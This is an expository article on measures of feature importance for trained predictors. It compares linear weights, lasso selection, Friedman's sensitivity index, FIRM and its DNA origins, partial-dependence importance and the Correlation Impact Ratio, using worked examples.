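# Feature importance for any trained predictor: universality, objectivity and the use of correlations between features

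## Three demands on a measure of feature importance

Feature importance is a number for how much one input, or one function of the inputs, matters to a trained predictor. Analysts compute it when a model is too complicated to read directly. A bank may want to know which entries on an application form drive its credit score, and a biologist may want to know which genes drive a predicted response to a drug. Many measures exist, and they often disagree. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a data scientist who trains a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features, such as temperature and season. The forest accounts for 90% of the variance in rentals on test data. Two standard importance measures agree on several of the six most important features but rank them differently,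 and she cannot tell from the numbers which ranking to trust.

*The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009) sets out three demands on a good measure. It should be "universal", meaning that it works for any learning machine and any feature. It should be "objective", meaning that rescaling a feature cannot distort it and that it does not choose arbitrarily among correlated features. And it should be "intelligent", meaning that it exploits the connections between related features. These demands are sensible but loosely worded, and turning them into tests requires defining some terms.

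### Scores, features and correlation

A learning method takes training examples and produces a fixed function, the trained predictor. For an input x, the predictor outputs a single real number, the score s(x), which may be a predicted price or a number whose sign decides between two classes. The input x is usually a list of input variables x1, x2 and so on. A feature is any real-valued function f(x) of the input, whether or not the predictor uses it. The simplest features are the input variables themselves. Other examples are the product of x1 and x2, and the function that equals 1 when x1 exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise.

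Inputs vary from case to case, so it helps to treat them as random. The correlation of two features measures how closely they follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. The conditional expectation of the score given a feature, written E[s(x) | f(x) = t], is the average score over all inputs for which the feature equals t. Suppose x1 and x2 are standard normal variables (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1) and have correlation 0.9. Then the conditional expectation of x1 given x2 = t is 0.9t, so learning that x2 is 2 raises the best guess for x1 from 0 to 1.8. The predictor s = x1 does not contain x2, yet x2 is highly informative about its score. Most of the disagreement between importance measures is about how to treat features like x2.

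### Explaining the predictor or explaining the data

A feature's importance can describe either the fixed function s or the process that generated the data. Zien and colleagues want to understand "the learner, rather than the problem". Ewald and colleagues think analysts often care more about the data and use the predictor as a stand-in. The two kinds of importance can easily differ. If two genes carry the same information about a disease, a predictor can ignore one of them without losing accuracy, and the gene it ignores may be the one that causes the disease.

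In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) ran one experiment for each aim. Both experiments compare two versions of the Shapley value, which is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added. One version credits only inputs that the predictor uses, while the other lets credit spread to correlated inputs. For the first experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on LendingClub loans. They then replaced each applicant's top-ranked features, up to ten, one at a time with the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking credited only inputs in use. This is expected, because changing an input that the formula omits cannot change the score.

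In their other experiment, the researchers used gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the sum of the expression levels of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a sparse linear model. This time the ranking that spread credit to correlated genes recovered more of the 40. So a rejected loan applicant and a biologist looking for genes to test can each be right to use a different measure on the same kind of model.

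More recent work divides the territory further. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, start from what it means for a feature to be irrelevant, and list several answers:

- functional: changing the feature while the others stay fixed never changes the prediction;
- marginal: the feature is statistically independent of the outcome;
- conditional: the feature adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known;
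- risk-based: the lowest achievable prediction error is the same without the feature;
- causal: intervening on the feature leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged.

They prove that some of these agree under strong assumptions. Randomising the feature, as in a controlled trial, makes the marginal and causal answers coincide. The functional and conditional answers coincide when the outcome is an exact, well-behaved function of the features and the other features do not determine the one in question. An exact copy of another feature violates that last assumption, and in practice the answers tend to differ when features are correlated. Ewald and colleagues add that no single importance score can give insight into more than one type of association.

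### Why a linear model's weights fail

Zien and colleagues argue that the size of a weight in a linear predictor, s(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b, is not a good measure of the input's importance, because it depends on the input's units. Suppose x1 is a distance in kilometres with weight 2, and x2 is some other quantity with weight 1. If we record the distance in metres instead, every value of x1 grows by a factor of 1,000, and dividing its weight by 1,000, to 0.002, leaves every score unchanged. Measured by weight, though, x1 has gone from twice as important as x2 to one five-hundredth as important.

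Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input fixes this defect, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor as the weight shrinks. It does not help with predictors that have no weight for each input. Kernel machines, such as support vector machines, compute a score by comparing a new example with each training example and adding up the results. Their weights belong to training examples, so in general we cannot tell from them how much an input matters.

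The repair also doesn't address correlation between features, which Zien and colleagues regard as the more harmful problem in practice. A weight describes how the score changes when one input changes and all the others stay fixed, which rarely happens when two inputs nearly always change together.

### Why feature selection fails

A popular alternative is to select inputs during training. The lasso does this for linear regression. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and an analyst can then treat the inputs with nonzero weights as the important ones.

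If two inputs are exact copies of each other and the best predictor gives them a total weight of 1, the splits (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all produce the same predictions and the same sum of absolute weights. The lasso penalises that sum, so its criterion is the same for all three splits. Zou and Hastie (2005) prove this in general form in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. Ridge regression instead penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 1 for the split (1, 0) and 0.5 for the equal split, so it always divides the weight equally between exact copies. Zou and Hastie prove the same for every strictly convex penalty. They designed the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, partly to get this behaviour while still setting some weights to zero.

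When two features are near copies of each other, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other. Small changes in the training data are enough to make it pick different variables, according to *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019). Zien and colleagues describe the choice as random, which is slightly too strong. Tibshirani (2012) shows in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* that when the feature values come from a continuous distribution, a given data set has exactly one lasso solution with probability one.

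When features are discrete, the lasso may have more than one solution even for a fixed data set. Tibshirani constructs an example with five observations and ten variables in which two algorithms solve the same lasso problem. Their fitted values are identical, but one algorithm gives the fourth variable a weight of 0.497 and the other gives it zero. Whether that variable appears important therefore depends on the algorithm used.

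An input with zero weight under the lasso may still be important. The zero weight shows only that the predictor can do without that input, and Zien and colleagues point out that a different, possibly disjoint set of inputs may predict just as well. They add that forcing a predictor to be sparse often reduces its accuracy, which is another reason to train the best predictor available and measure importance afterwards.

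### Four conditions

The demand for objectivity bundles two separate properties, and a measure can have one without the other. Splitting it gives four conditions that one can check:

- Universality: the measure yields a value for any trained predictor and for any feature, including features that the predictor does not use.
- Invariance to rescaling: multiplying a feature by a constant, and adjusting the predictor so that every score stays the same, leaves the importance unchanged.
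- No arbitrary choice: if two predictors give nearly the same scores on the inputs that actually occur, but divide the weight differently among correlated features, their importances are nearly the same.
- Use of dependence: if the predictor and each feature's own distribution stay fixed and only the correlation between features changes, the importances respond.

Chen and colleagues give a reason for the clause about unused features. A linear model can depend, through correlations, on a sensitive attribute that its designers deliberately left out. To detect this, an auditor needs a measure that doesn't automatically assign zero importance to the missing attribute.

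Invariance to rescaling needs care, because "rescaling a feature" can mean two things. In the kilometre example the predictor stays the same function of the underlying distance and only the notation changes. If an analyst instead rescales the data before training, the learning method may produce a different predictor. Ridge regression is a clear case. For uncorrelated features and noise-free data, the formulas in Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, imply that ridge regression multiplies the true weight by

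S / (S + λ/c²),

where S is the sum of squares of the centred feature, λ is the strength of the penalty and c is the factor by which the analyst multiplied the feature before training. With S equal to λ and c = 1, the predictor learns half of the true effect. With c = 1,000 it learns practically all of it.

The lasso is sensitive in the same way. Larsson and Wallin fitted it to four real data sets under two common scalings, one dividing each feature by its standard deviation and the other by its largest absolute value. On one of them, triazines, the five features with the largest weights under the first scaling all had weight zero under the second. Scaling affects a nearest-neighbour predictor even more directly. This predictor averages the outcomes of the most similar training examples, and an input multiplied by 1,000 almost alone determines which examples count as similar. Scaling does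 not affect boosted decision trees. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, notes that his tree-boosting procedures give the same result when an input is replaced by its logarithm or any other strictly increasing function of it.

The condition applies only when the predictor is fixed. If importances change after rescaling and retraining, the measure may still be sound, because the predictor has changed too.

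The condition against arbitrary choice conflicts with Dummy, an axiom proposed by Sundararajan and Najmi and discussed by Chen and colleagues, which requires that a feature that never changes the output receive zero importance. If two features have a correlation very close to 1, the predictors s = x1 and s = x2 give almost identical scores on every input that occurs. Under Dummy, all the importance goes to x1 in the first case and to x2 in the second, while the condition against arbitrary choice requires nearly equal importances in both. No measure can satisfy both requirements unless it treats every feature as unimportant. Zien and colleagues keep the condition and reject Dummy, so anyone who accepts their demands has to accept that a feature may be important to a predictor whose formula does not include it.

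### Two worked examples

Two small examples make it possible to compare measures by hand.

Example A has two standard normal features, x1 and x2, with correlation 0.9, and two predictors, s = x1 and s = (x1 + x2)/2. A lasso might produce something like the first and ridge regression something like the second. The predictors are nearly interchangeable. Their scores have a correlation of 0.97 and a mean squared difference of 0.05, compared with a variance of about 1 for each score. Some importance measures use a loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, and therefore need a target. For these, the target is each predictor's own output and the loss is the squared error. The loss therefore starts at zero, and any increase comes from what the measure does to the feature.

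The example shows that a small change in the scores can change whether a feature counts as irrelevant. For s = x1, the feature x2 is irrelevant in the functional, conditional and risk-based senses that Raskutti and colleagues distinguish, and relevant only in the marginal sense. For s = (x1 + x2)/2, which gives almost the same scores, x2 is relevant in all four senses.

Example B starts from two independent standard normal variables, a signal z and a noise n. The features are x1 = z + n and x2 = n, the target is z, and the predictor is s = x1 − x2. For instance, x1 could be a recording of a voice together with the hum of a machine, and x2 a recording of the hum alone. Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves the voice, so the predictor is perfect. The features have variances 2 and 1 and a correlation of about 0.71. On its own, x2 is useless because it is independent of z. The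 best prediction from x1 alone is x1/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5, and adding x2 reduces the error to zero. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable. How much importance it deserves, if any, depends on which kind of relevance one means.

### Friedman's sensitivity index

Zien and colleagues credit one earlier measure with being both universal and objective. It comes from Friedman, who introduced it to summarise boosted trees. For an input variable xj it is

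I(xj) = √( E[ (∂s/∂xj)² · Var(xj) ] ).

The partial derivative ∂s/∂xj is the rate at which the score changes when xj moves and the other inputs stay fixed. The index squares this rate, multiplies it by the variance of xj, averages over the distribution of the inputs and takes the square root. For a linear predictor, the derivative is the weight, so the index equals the absolute weight times the standard deviation of the input. The index therefore extends the repaired weight from the kilometre example to curved functions.

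The measure is invariant to rescaling because multiplying xj by c divides the squared derivative by c² and multiplies the variance by c², so the two factors cancel.

On Example A the index gives (1, 0) for s = x1 and (0.5, 0.5) for s = (x1 + x2)/2. In one sense these values are not arbitrary, because the index is a fixed formula that adds no choice of its own, which may be why Zien and colleagues call it objective. But the values still depend on which predictor the learning method chose. Zien and colleagues' own test for a good measure is stricter. They compare lasso-like and ridge-like weights on two almost perfectly correlated features and look for similar importances. The index fails this test however strong the correlation becomes. As the correlation approaches 1, the two predictors become indistinguishable on real inputs, yet the index still gives them the same two different results.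 The difference comes from how the formulas would respond if x2 changed while x1 stayed fixed, which does not happen in that limit.

The same values show that, for a linear predictor, the index does not depend on the correlation between features. On Example B it is about 1.41 for x1 and 1 for x2. These numbers fairly describe the subtraction inside the predictor, but they do not show that x2 matters only because it is correlated with x1.

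Calling the index "universal" also overstates its reach. A decision tree produces a score that is constant within regions and jumps at their borders, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. For example, a predictor that returns 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise uses only x1, but the formula gives x1 an importance of zero if the jump is ignored. Friedman says that the index "does not strictly exist" for trees. He replaces it with a surrogate that adds up the reductions in squared error from all the splits on a variable and averages the total over the trees. In a small simulation with ten inputs whose true weights had sizes from 1 to 10, the surrogate ranked the inputs correctly in all ten trials, but it is a different measure and works only for trees.

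The index also covers only input variables. A predictor has no well-defined partial derivative with respect to the product of x1 and x2, because nothing determines what should stay fixed while the product changes. Zien and colleagues seem to have used "universal" to refer only to the range of learning machines, since later in the same paper they present their own measure, FIRM, as the first "totally" universal one.

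The index has another weakness, unrelated to correlation. It relies on derivatives, which measure steepness, and a function can be steep even if its value stays within a narrow range. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal variables and let s = x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2). The second term never changes the score by more than 0.01 in either direction, but its derivative ranges from −10 to 10. The index is 1 for x1 and about 7 for x2.

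Specialists in the sensitivity analysis of computer simulations use the expected squared derivative with this in mind. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) describes it as a screening tool that takes little computation. It yields an upper bound on the total Sobol index, the share of the score's variance that an input explains alone or jointly with other inputs. A small value therefore justifies dropping an input, but a large value, like the 7 above, doesn't show whether the input is important. For predictors trained on data, *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) calls derivative-based indices problematic as importance measures and sets them aside.

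Zien and colleagues object instead that the index misses indirect effects. When x1 changes in real data, x2 usually changes with it and may also move the score, so the net effect can be larger or smaller than the derivative suggests. They therefore average the score over the inputs that actually occur with a given value of the feature, which gives the conditional expectation. Eight years earlier, Friedman had considered the same kind of average for plotting how a prediction depends on an input. He preferred a different one because the conditional average mixes the predictor's real dependence on a variable with apparent dependence that comes only from associations among the inputs. For s = x1 in Example A, the conditional average of the score rises with x2 at a rate of 0.9, although x2 does not appear in the formula. Friedman counts that slope as contamination, while Zien and colleagues think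 a good measure should use it.

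## The Feature Importance Ranking Measure

FIRM, the measure that Zien and colleagues built on this conditional average, grew out of work on DNA. Biologists use classifiers to find signals in a genome, such as the points where genes start. Support vector machines with specialised sequence kernels were often the most accurate classifiers for this, but people could hardly understand their decision rules. To address this, Sonnenburg, Zien and colleagues (2008) proposed the positional oligomer importance matrix in *POIMs*. The matrix contains an importance score for each possible oligomer (a short stretch of DNA) at each position.

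### Substrings in DNA sequences

Kernel machines usually have no weight for each feature, but these sequence classifiers are an exception. Every substring up to some maximum length has a weight for each position, and the score is the sum of the weights of all the substrings that occur in the sequence.

Ranking substrings by weight works badly, because substrings overlap. A sequence with GATTACA at position 30 necessarily has ATTA at position 31, so the effect of GATTACA on the score includes the weight of ATTA and of every other substring inside it. The importance matrix takes this into account by comparing two averages over random sequences X:

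Q′(z, j) = E[s(X) | substring z occurs at position j] − E[s(X)].

Suppose that GAT at position 10 has a weight of 1, all other weights are zero, and all four letters are equally likely at every position. The average score is then 1/64, or about 0.016, and the importances are as follows.

| Substring | Position | Expected score if present | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 10 | 1 | 0.984 |
| GA | 10 | 0.25 | 0.234 |
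| ATT | 11 | 0.25 | 0.234 |
| GCT | 10 | 0 | −0.016 |
| any | 13 or later | 0.016 | 0 |

GATT, GA and ATT have no weight of their own. They matter because GATT guarantees that GAT is present, and GA and ATT make it more likely. GCT rules GAT out.

Zien, Philips and Sonnenburg (2007), in *Computing Positional Oligomer Importance Matrices (POIMs)*, give two reasons for subtracting the overall average. A change in the expected score is easy to interpret, whereas the expected score itself means little without knowing the classifier's cutoff. The subtraction also shortens the calculation by removing every substring that is independent of z. This matters because there are about a million possible substrings of length 10 at each position. Their algorithm avoids summing over all of them separately for each z by building the sums for one length from those for neighbouring lengths.

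### From substrings to any feature

A substring is either present or absent, so one difference between averages describes its effect. A feature such as income takes many values, and each value has its own average score. Zien and colleagues therefore define FIRM in two steps. The first is the conditional expected score,

q(t) = E[s(X) | f(X) = t],

which is a function of the feature's value t. The second is the standard deviation of that function over the values that the feature takes in the data:

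Q = √Var[ q(f(X)) ].

If q is flat, knowing the feature does not change the expected score, and Q is zero. If q varies a lot, the feature is important.

Neither step refers to the inner workings of the predictor, and f can be any function of the input. FIRM is therefore universal in both senses, at least as a definition. It also handles the two predictors on which Friedman's sensitivity index failed. For the predictor that returns 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise, q jumps from 0 to 1, and the importance of x1 is 0.5 instead of the index's zero. For s = x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2), the importance of x2 is about 0.007 instead of the index's 7, because FIRM measures how far the score moves, not how steeply.

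FIRM has the same units as the score, so doubling every score doubles every importance. This does not affect the ranking of features within one predictor. To compare different predictors, Zien and colleagues recommend dividing each importance by the standard deviation of the score.

### Linear scores with Gaussian inputs

For a linear score s(x) = w·x + b and normally distributed inputs with mean zero, FIRM has a simple formula. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, so that Σjj is the variance of xj and Σkj is its covariance with xk. For normal variables, the expected value of xk given xj = t is t·Σkj/Σjj. Putting these expected values into the score gives

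q(t) = b + t·(Σw)j / Σjj,

where (Σw)j is the j-th entry of the vector Σw. This is a straight line in t. Its standard deviation is the size of its slope times the standard deviation of xj, which is √Σjj. If D is the diagonal matrix of the inputs' standard deviations, the importances of all the inputs together are

Q = D⁻¹Σw.

The sign of the formula's result shows whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases. FIRM is the absolute value of that result. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to each weight times its input's standard deviation, which is the corrected weight from the kilometre example.

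The entry (Σw)j is also the covariance between xj and the score. In this setting, then, FIRM equals the absolute correlation between the feature and the score, times the standard deviation of the score. (Up to scaling, Σw is also what neuroimaging researchers call an activation pattern.)

In Example A, the formula gives (1, 0.9) for s = x1 and (0.95, 0.95) for s = (x1 + x2)/2, while Friedman's index gave (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). With correlation ρ, the FIRM values are (1, ρ) and ((1 + ρ)/2, (1 + ρ)/2), so both pairs approach (1, 1) as the features become copies of each other. At ρ = 0, they are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). FIRM therefore depends on the dependence between features, even when the predictor stays fixed.

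In Example B, Σw is (1, 0) and the importances are (0.71, 0). The noise recording x2 has zero importance although the predictor subtracts it. Since x1 contains the same noise, when x2 rises by 1, x1 on average also rises by 1 and the difference between them does not change. The direct effect of x2 on the score and its indirect effect through x1 therefore cancel. But a user who deleted x2 because of this zero would lose the perfect prediction.

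### Binary features

If a feature takes only two values, a and b, with probabilities pa and pb, then q also takes only two values, qa and qb. The variance of such a variable is pa·pb·(qa − qb)², so

Q = (qa − qb)·√(pa·pb),

again with a sign that one can drop. This holds for any score and any distribution of the other inputs. It makes FIRM easy to estimate for binary features, since the only unknowns are two averages and a proportion. Analysts can also treat a categorical feature as a set of binary ones, with one indicator for each category.

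The formula also applies to combinations of inputs. Suppose a score is the sum of two independent inputs, each equal to −1 or +1 with probability one half. Each input has importance 1. The feature "both inputs are +1" is true a quarter of the time. The average score is 2 when it is true and −2/3 otherwise, which gives an importance of 2/√3, or about 1.15. The conjunction is more important than either input, although the predictor has no term for it.

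The square root makes FIRM small for rare features. If a feature holds for one applicant in 10,000 and raises the average score by 10, its importance is only about 0.1. The positional matrices don't reduce the importance of rare features in this way. For a substring that occurs with probability p, FIRM (Q) is related to the positional matrix value (Q′) by Q = Q′·√(p/(1 − p)). (The 2009 paper inverts the fraction in its final formula, but its own derivation gives this version.) With equally likely letters, the factor is 0.58 for a single letter and about 1/128 for a substring of seven. The two measures rank substrings of the same length identically, but they can rank a short substring and a long one differently.

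### Invariance and stability

Zien and colleagues show that rescaling a feature leaves FIRM unchanged in the cases they can solve, including all binary features, and suggest that FIRM generally behaves well. Their definition implies the much stronger result that FIRM stays the same under any one-to-one recoding of a feature.

To prove this, let g be a one-to-one function and replace the feature f by g(f). The recoded feature equals g(t) on exactly the inputs where the original feature equals t, so the average score over those inputs is the same. Every input therefore keeps its conditional expected score, and the standard deviation of those scores does not change. An analyst can measure income in dollars, thousands of dollars or logarithms and get the same importance, provided that the predictor remains the same function of the person's actual income. A recoding that merges values, such as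 rounding income to the nearest thousand, can lower the importance but not raise it.

This result applies to exact FIRM. When data are scarce, Zien and colleagues suggest fitting a straight line to the conditional expected score and using its slope. The slope's absolute value times the feature's standard deviation is |Cov(s, f)| / sd(f). Shifting or rescaling the feature does not change this quantity, but other recodings can. If s = x and x is standard normal, exact FIRM is 1 whether the feature is x or x³, while the linear approximation gives 1 for x and 3/√15, or about 0.77, for x³. The approximation never exceeds exact FIRM, and it can be zero even when exact FIRM is not. For s = x², it gives x an importance of zero, while the exact value is about 1.41. The two always agree for binary features, because a straight line can pass through any two points.

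A second fact settles the condition against arbitrary choice. For any two predictors s and s′ and any feature f,

|Q(s) − Q(s′)| ≤ sd(s − s′).

To prove the bound, let d = s − s′. Conditional expectation is linear, so the conditional expected scores of s and s′ differ by the conditional expectation of d. By the triangle inequality for standard deviations, the two importances differ by at most the standard deviation of that conditional expectation. The variance of d is the variance of its conditional expectation plus its average variance given f, so the conditional expectation varies no more than d does, and the importances differ by at most the standard deviation of d.

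In Example A the predictors differ by (x1 − x2)/2, which has a standard deviation of 0.22. The importances of x1 and x2 each differ by 0.05 between them, well within the limit. The same limit holds for any other feature one could define, such as x1·x2 or an indicator that x1 exceeds 3, but Friedman's index does not guarantee it.

The bound applies to importance values, not to their ranks. For s = x1, x1 is ahead of x2 by 0.1, and for s = (x1 + x2)/2 the two features tie. A third predictor with slightly more weight on x2 would put x2 ahead. Retraining can therefore still reverse the order of features with similar importances.

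### The share of variance that a feature explains

Squaring FIRM and dividing by the variance of the score gives

Q² / Var(s) = Var( E[s(X) | f(X)] ) / Var( s(X) ).

When the feature is an input variable, this is the first-order Sobol index from sensitivity analysis, the share of the score's variance that the input explains by itself. FIRM and the first-order Sobol index therefore give the same ranking of inputs.

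The identity puts FIRM on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the feature determines the score. The values can be read as shares of the variance only when the inputs are independent, in which case the first-order indices add up to at most 1. In Example A the indices are 1 and 0.81 for s = x1, and 0.95 and 0.95 for s = (x1 + x2)/2. Their sums, 1.81 and 1.90, exceed 1 because the features carry much of the same information and each index counts all of it. In Example B the indices are 0.5 and 0, so half of the variance is not explained by either input alone. A user who sees high FIRM values for ten features can't tell whether the features represent separate influences or all measure the same one.

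### Three experiments

Zien and colleagues tested FIRM on artificial data in three small experiments. In the first, they trained a support vector machine on the Boolean formula "x1, or neither x1 nor x2", which is false only when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1. The training set was the complete eight-row truth table for x1, x2 and an irrelevant third variable. The kernel let the machine use single variables and products of pairs.

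Calculated by hand, with labels of +1 for true and −1 for false, the FIRM importances are 0.5 for x1, −0.5 for x2 and 0 for x3. The conjunction "not x1, and x2" gets −0.87, equal in magnitude to the standard deviation of the labels, because this feature determines them completely. The machine's raw weights showed little of this structure. The largest weight was for x2 and the second largest was for the product of x1 and x2, while a combination such as "x1, and not x2" had no weight because the kernel did not represent it. When the researchers applied FIRM to the machine, "x1, and not x2" ranked highest, which they considered closer to the truth.

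It still did not match the truth, because the machine had not learned the formula. The machine gave a score of 1.67 to the one case that should have been negative, and a faithful importance measure has to reflect such a mistake.

The second experiment used two classes of points in three dimensions. The second dimension separated the classes best, the first helped somewhat, and the third was noise. The researchers applied the straight-line approximation to a linear support vector machine and found the steepest slope for the second dimension and almost no slope for the third. This is only a sanity check, because they report no other measure for comparison.

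The third experiment is the most informative. The researchers generated random DNA sequences and planted the motif GATTACA in those of the positive class, at positions scattered around 35 with a standard deviation of 7. In each copy they picked one letter and redrew it at random, so about three quarters of the copies contained an error. They then trained a support vector machine on 2,500 positive and 2,500 negative sequences, and compared all substrings of length seven by weight and by FIRM.

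The weights were a poor guide to feature importance. The weight of GATTACA varied erratically from position to position, and the weights of sequences one or two letters away from it looked no different from those of random sequences. FIRM ranked GATTACA highest at positions between 20 and 50, where most of the copies were, and also gave clearly raised values to sequences with one wrong letter.

The reason is that the complete motif is an unreliable clue. It survives intact in about 25% of the planted copies, while any given three-letter piece survives in 68%, so the machine put much of its weight on short pieces. FIRM uses the average score of sequences that contain GATTACA. These sequences contain all of the motif's pieces, so the weights of the pieces add up. For the same reason, FIRM can identify a motif that occurs in no training sequence.

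The researchers computed these averages over sequences of independent, equally likely letters, so FIRM used overlaps between features here, not correlations between the inputs. The experiment is good evidence that FIRM can recover a pattern that a predictor stores in fragments, but it does not show how well FIRM works when an analyst must first estimate the correlations from data.

### Computation and interactions

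Zien and colleagues acknowledge that computing FIRM exactly is in general infeasible. The main practical obstacle is estimating the average score at each value of the feature, which the definition requires. If the feature is continuous, a data set seldom contains two examples with exactly the same value.

One remedy is to sort the values into bins and average the score within each bin, but this inflates the importance of irrelevant features. If an analyst divides 1,000 examples into 50 equal bins using a feature unrelated to the score, the bin averages still differ by chance, and their expected variance is about 49/1,000 of the variance of the score. The feature then appears to have an importance of about 0.22 standard deviations of the score. With one example per bin, every feature would look as important as possible. Wider bins reduce this error but blur the shape of q.

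For normally distributed inputs and a nonlinear score, Zien and colleagues approximate the score by its tangent at the mean of the inputs. They then apply the linear formula with the partial derivatives at the mean in place of the weights, which requires only those derivatives and the covariance matrix. This approximation reintroduces the weakness of Friedman's index. For s = x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2), it gives x2 an importance of 10 instead of the exact 0.007. For s = x1², it gives x1 an importance of zero because the tangent at the mean is flat.

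Even exact FIRM can assign zero importance to an input on which the score depends. An example is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, a score that equals 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. Whatever the value of one bit, the other is equally likely to match it or differ, so the average score is 0.5. Each bit therefore has zero importance, although together they determine the score. The feature "the bits differ" has importance 0.5, the largest possible for this score.

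FIRM can therefore detect the interaction, but only if the analyst thinks to test it. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs to test, and far more combinations of three or more inputs. FIRM is also zero in a different case that Zien and colleagues discuss, where the score is linear and the feature is the exclusive-or of two independent inputs. Zero is correct in that case because a linear score can't represent exclusive-or.

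### The Measure of Feature Importance

Vidovic, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Importance Measure for Non-linear Learning Algorithms*, address both problems. Their Measure of Feature Importance multiplies the score by a second function of the input, φ, before taking the conditional average:

S(t) = E[ s(X)·φ(X) | f(X) = t ].

If φ is always 1, this is FIRM's conditional expected score. Other choices of φ can reveal interactions. For example, if the two bits are coded as −1 and +1 and the score is their product, the score is exclusive-or up to a change of sign. The average score given x2 = t is then zero, but with φ = x1 the formula gives t, because x1² is always 1. The analyst still has to find the interaction by pairing the right φ with the right f. Because S is proportional to φ, changing the units of φ also changes the result.

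A second version of the measure uses kernels to compare inputs in pairs. It is large when inputs with similar scores also have similar values of φ, so it can detect nonlinear relations between φ and the score. It still cannot detect the importance of a single exclusive-or input, because that input is statistically independent of the score.

Vidovic and colleagues compute the measure by averaging over a sample of inputs. They tested the kernel version on images of handwritten digits, using a support vector machine and a small convolutional neural network, with 1,000 sampled images for each. For both predictors, the most important pixels lay where an extra stroke would turn a 3 into an 8. Blurring pixels in order of importance reduced accuracy faster than blurring them at random. However, random order is a weak baseline, and the researchers compared their ranking with no other measure. They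 also found that running time grew almost exponentially with the number of samples, and recommended using between 500 and 2,000.

A follow-up, *ML2Motif* (Vidovic, Kloft and colleagues, 2017), argues that Zien and colleagues gave up on direct estimation too early, and that sampling makes the conditional average practical for any predictor. They define the measure using inputs drawn uniformly from all possible inputs. That suits DNA, where the interesting connections come from overlapping substrings. For a table of numerical inputs, drawing uniformly over the full range of every column would make the columns independent, so the measure would no longer use the correlations between them.

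### Partial dependence under the name FIRM

Many analysts are likely to meet FIRM through the R package vip, whose "firm" method computes a different measure. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) introduced this measure, which is based on partial dependence, the average that Friedman preferred for his plots. The partial dependence for x1 at the value t is the average prediction after setting x1 to t in every row of the data and leaving the other inputs unchanged. The importance of x1 is the standard deviation of these averages over the values of x1. If x1 is categorical, the method uses a quarter of the range of the averages instead.

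Their 2018 paper does not cite Zien and colleagues. *Variable Importance Plots* (Greenwell and Boehmke, 2020) does, and presents the method as a version of FIRM. Both measures take the standard deviation of a curve, but they compute the curve differently. FIRM averages over the inputs that actually occur with x1 = t, whereas partial dependence combines x1 = t with values of the other inputs that may never occur with it.

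The two averages are equal if the inputs are independent, but differ greatly if they are correlated. For a linear score, the slope of the partial dependence curve is the weight, so the importance is the absolute weight times the input's standard deviation. This gives (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) in Example A, and (1.41, 1) in Example B. These values equal Friedman's sensitivity index. The method therefore doesn't account for correlations between features and reproduces the lasso's arbitrary choices, the two defects that FIRM was meant to correct. It also works only for input variables and groups of them, because overwriting a product such as x1·x2 requires deciding what to do with its factors.

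The supporting experiments could not have exposed this, because they used a standard benchmark whose ten inputs are independent, so exact FIRM would have given the same values as partial dependence. Only five of the inputs affect the outcome. Greenwell and colleagues trained a neural network on this benchmark, and their measure ranked those five highest. Two older methods based on the network's weights each ranked at least one irrelevant input above a relevant one.

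The package has an option that handles interactions better. It measures how much each row's curve varies and then averages the results, rather than averaging the curves first. In the exclusive-or example, every row's curve jumps between 0 and 1, so both bits receive a positive importance. Greenwell and Boehmke recommend this option as the safest choice. They add that a modified partial dependence might suit strongly dependent features, but say they have not given it much thought. A more recent guide, vip's *Variable importance plots*, still describes "firm" as an estimate based on partial dependence. An analyst who wants the measure of Zien and colleagues has to compute it separately.

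### The Correlation Impact Ratio

A recent proposal avoids conditional averages altogether. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, measure how consistently a feature and the predictor's output move together. They first centre both by subtracting the midpoint between the lower and upper quartiles, which limits the influence of outliers. For each example they multiply the centred feature by the centred output. The product is positive if both lie on the same side of their centres and negative otherwise. If N is the sum of these products and D the sum of their absolute values, the Correlation Impact Ratio is

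CIR = ½·(1 + N/D).

It ranges from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means the feature and output always move in the same direction, 0 means they always move in opposite directions, and ½ means there is no overall tendency. The calculation needs one pass through stored data and predictions, with no further calls to the predictor.

Shifting a feature or multiplying it by a positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged. In Example A, with unlimited data, the ratio is 1 for x1 and 0.99 for x2 when s = x1, and above 0.99 for both when s = (x1 + x2)/2. In Example B it is 0.94 for x1 and exactly ½ for x2. In these examples the ratio, like FIRM, uses the correlation between features, gives similar results for similar predictors, and treats the suppressor variable as neutral. For normal inputs and a linear score, it depends only on the correlation between feature and score, as FIRM does after standardisation.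 However, it compresses the differences between strong correlations, so a correlation of 0.71 already gives a ratio of 0.94.

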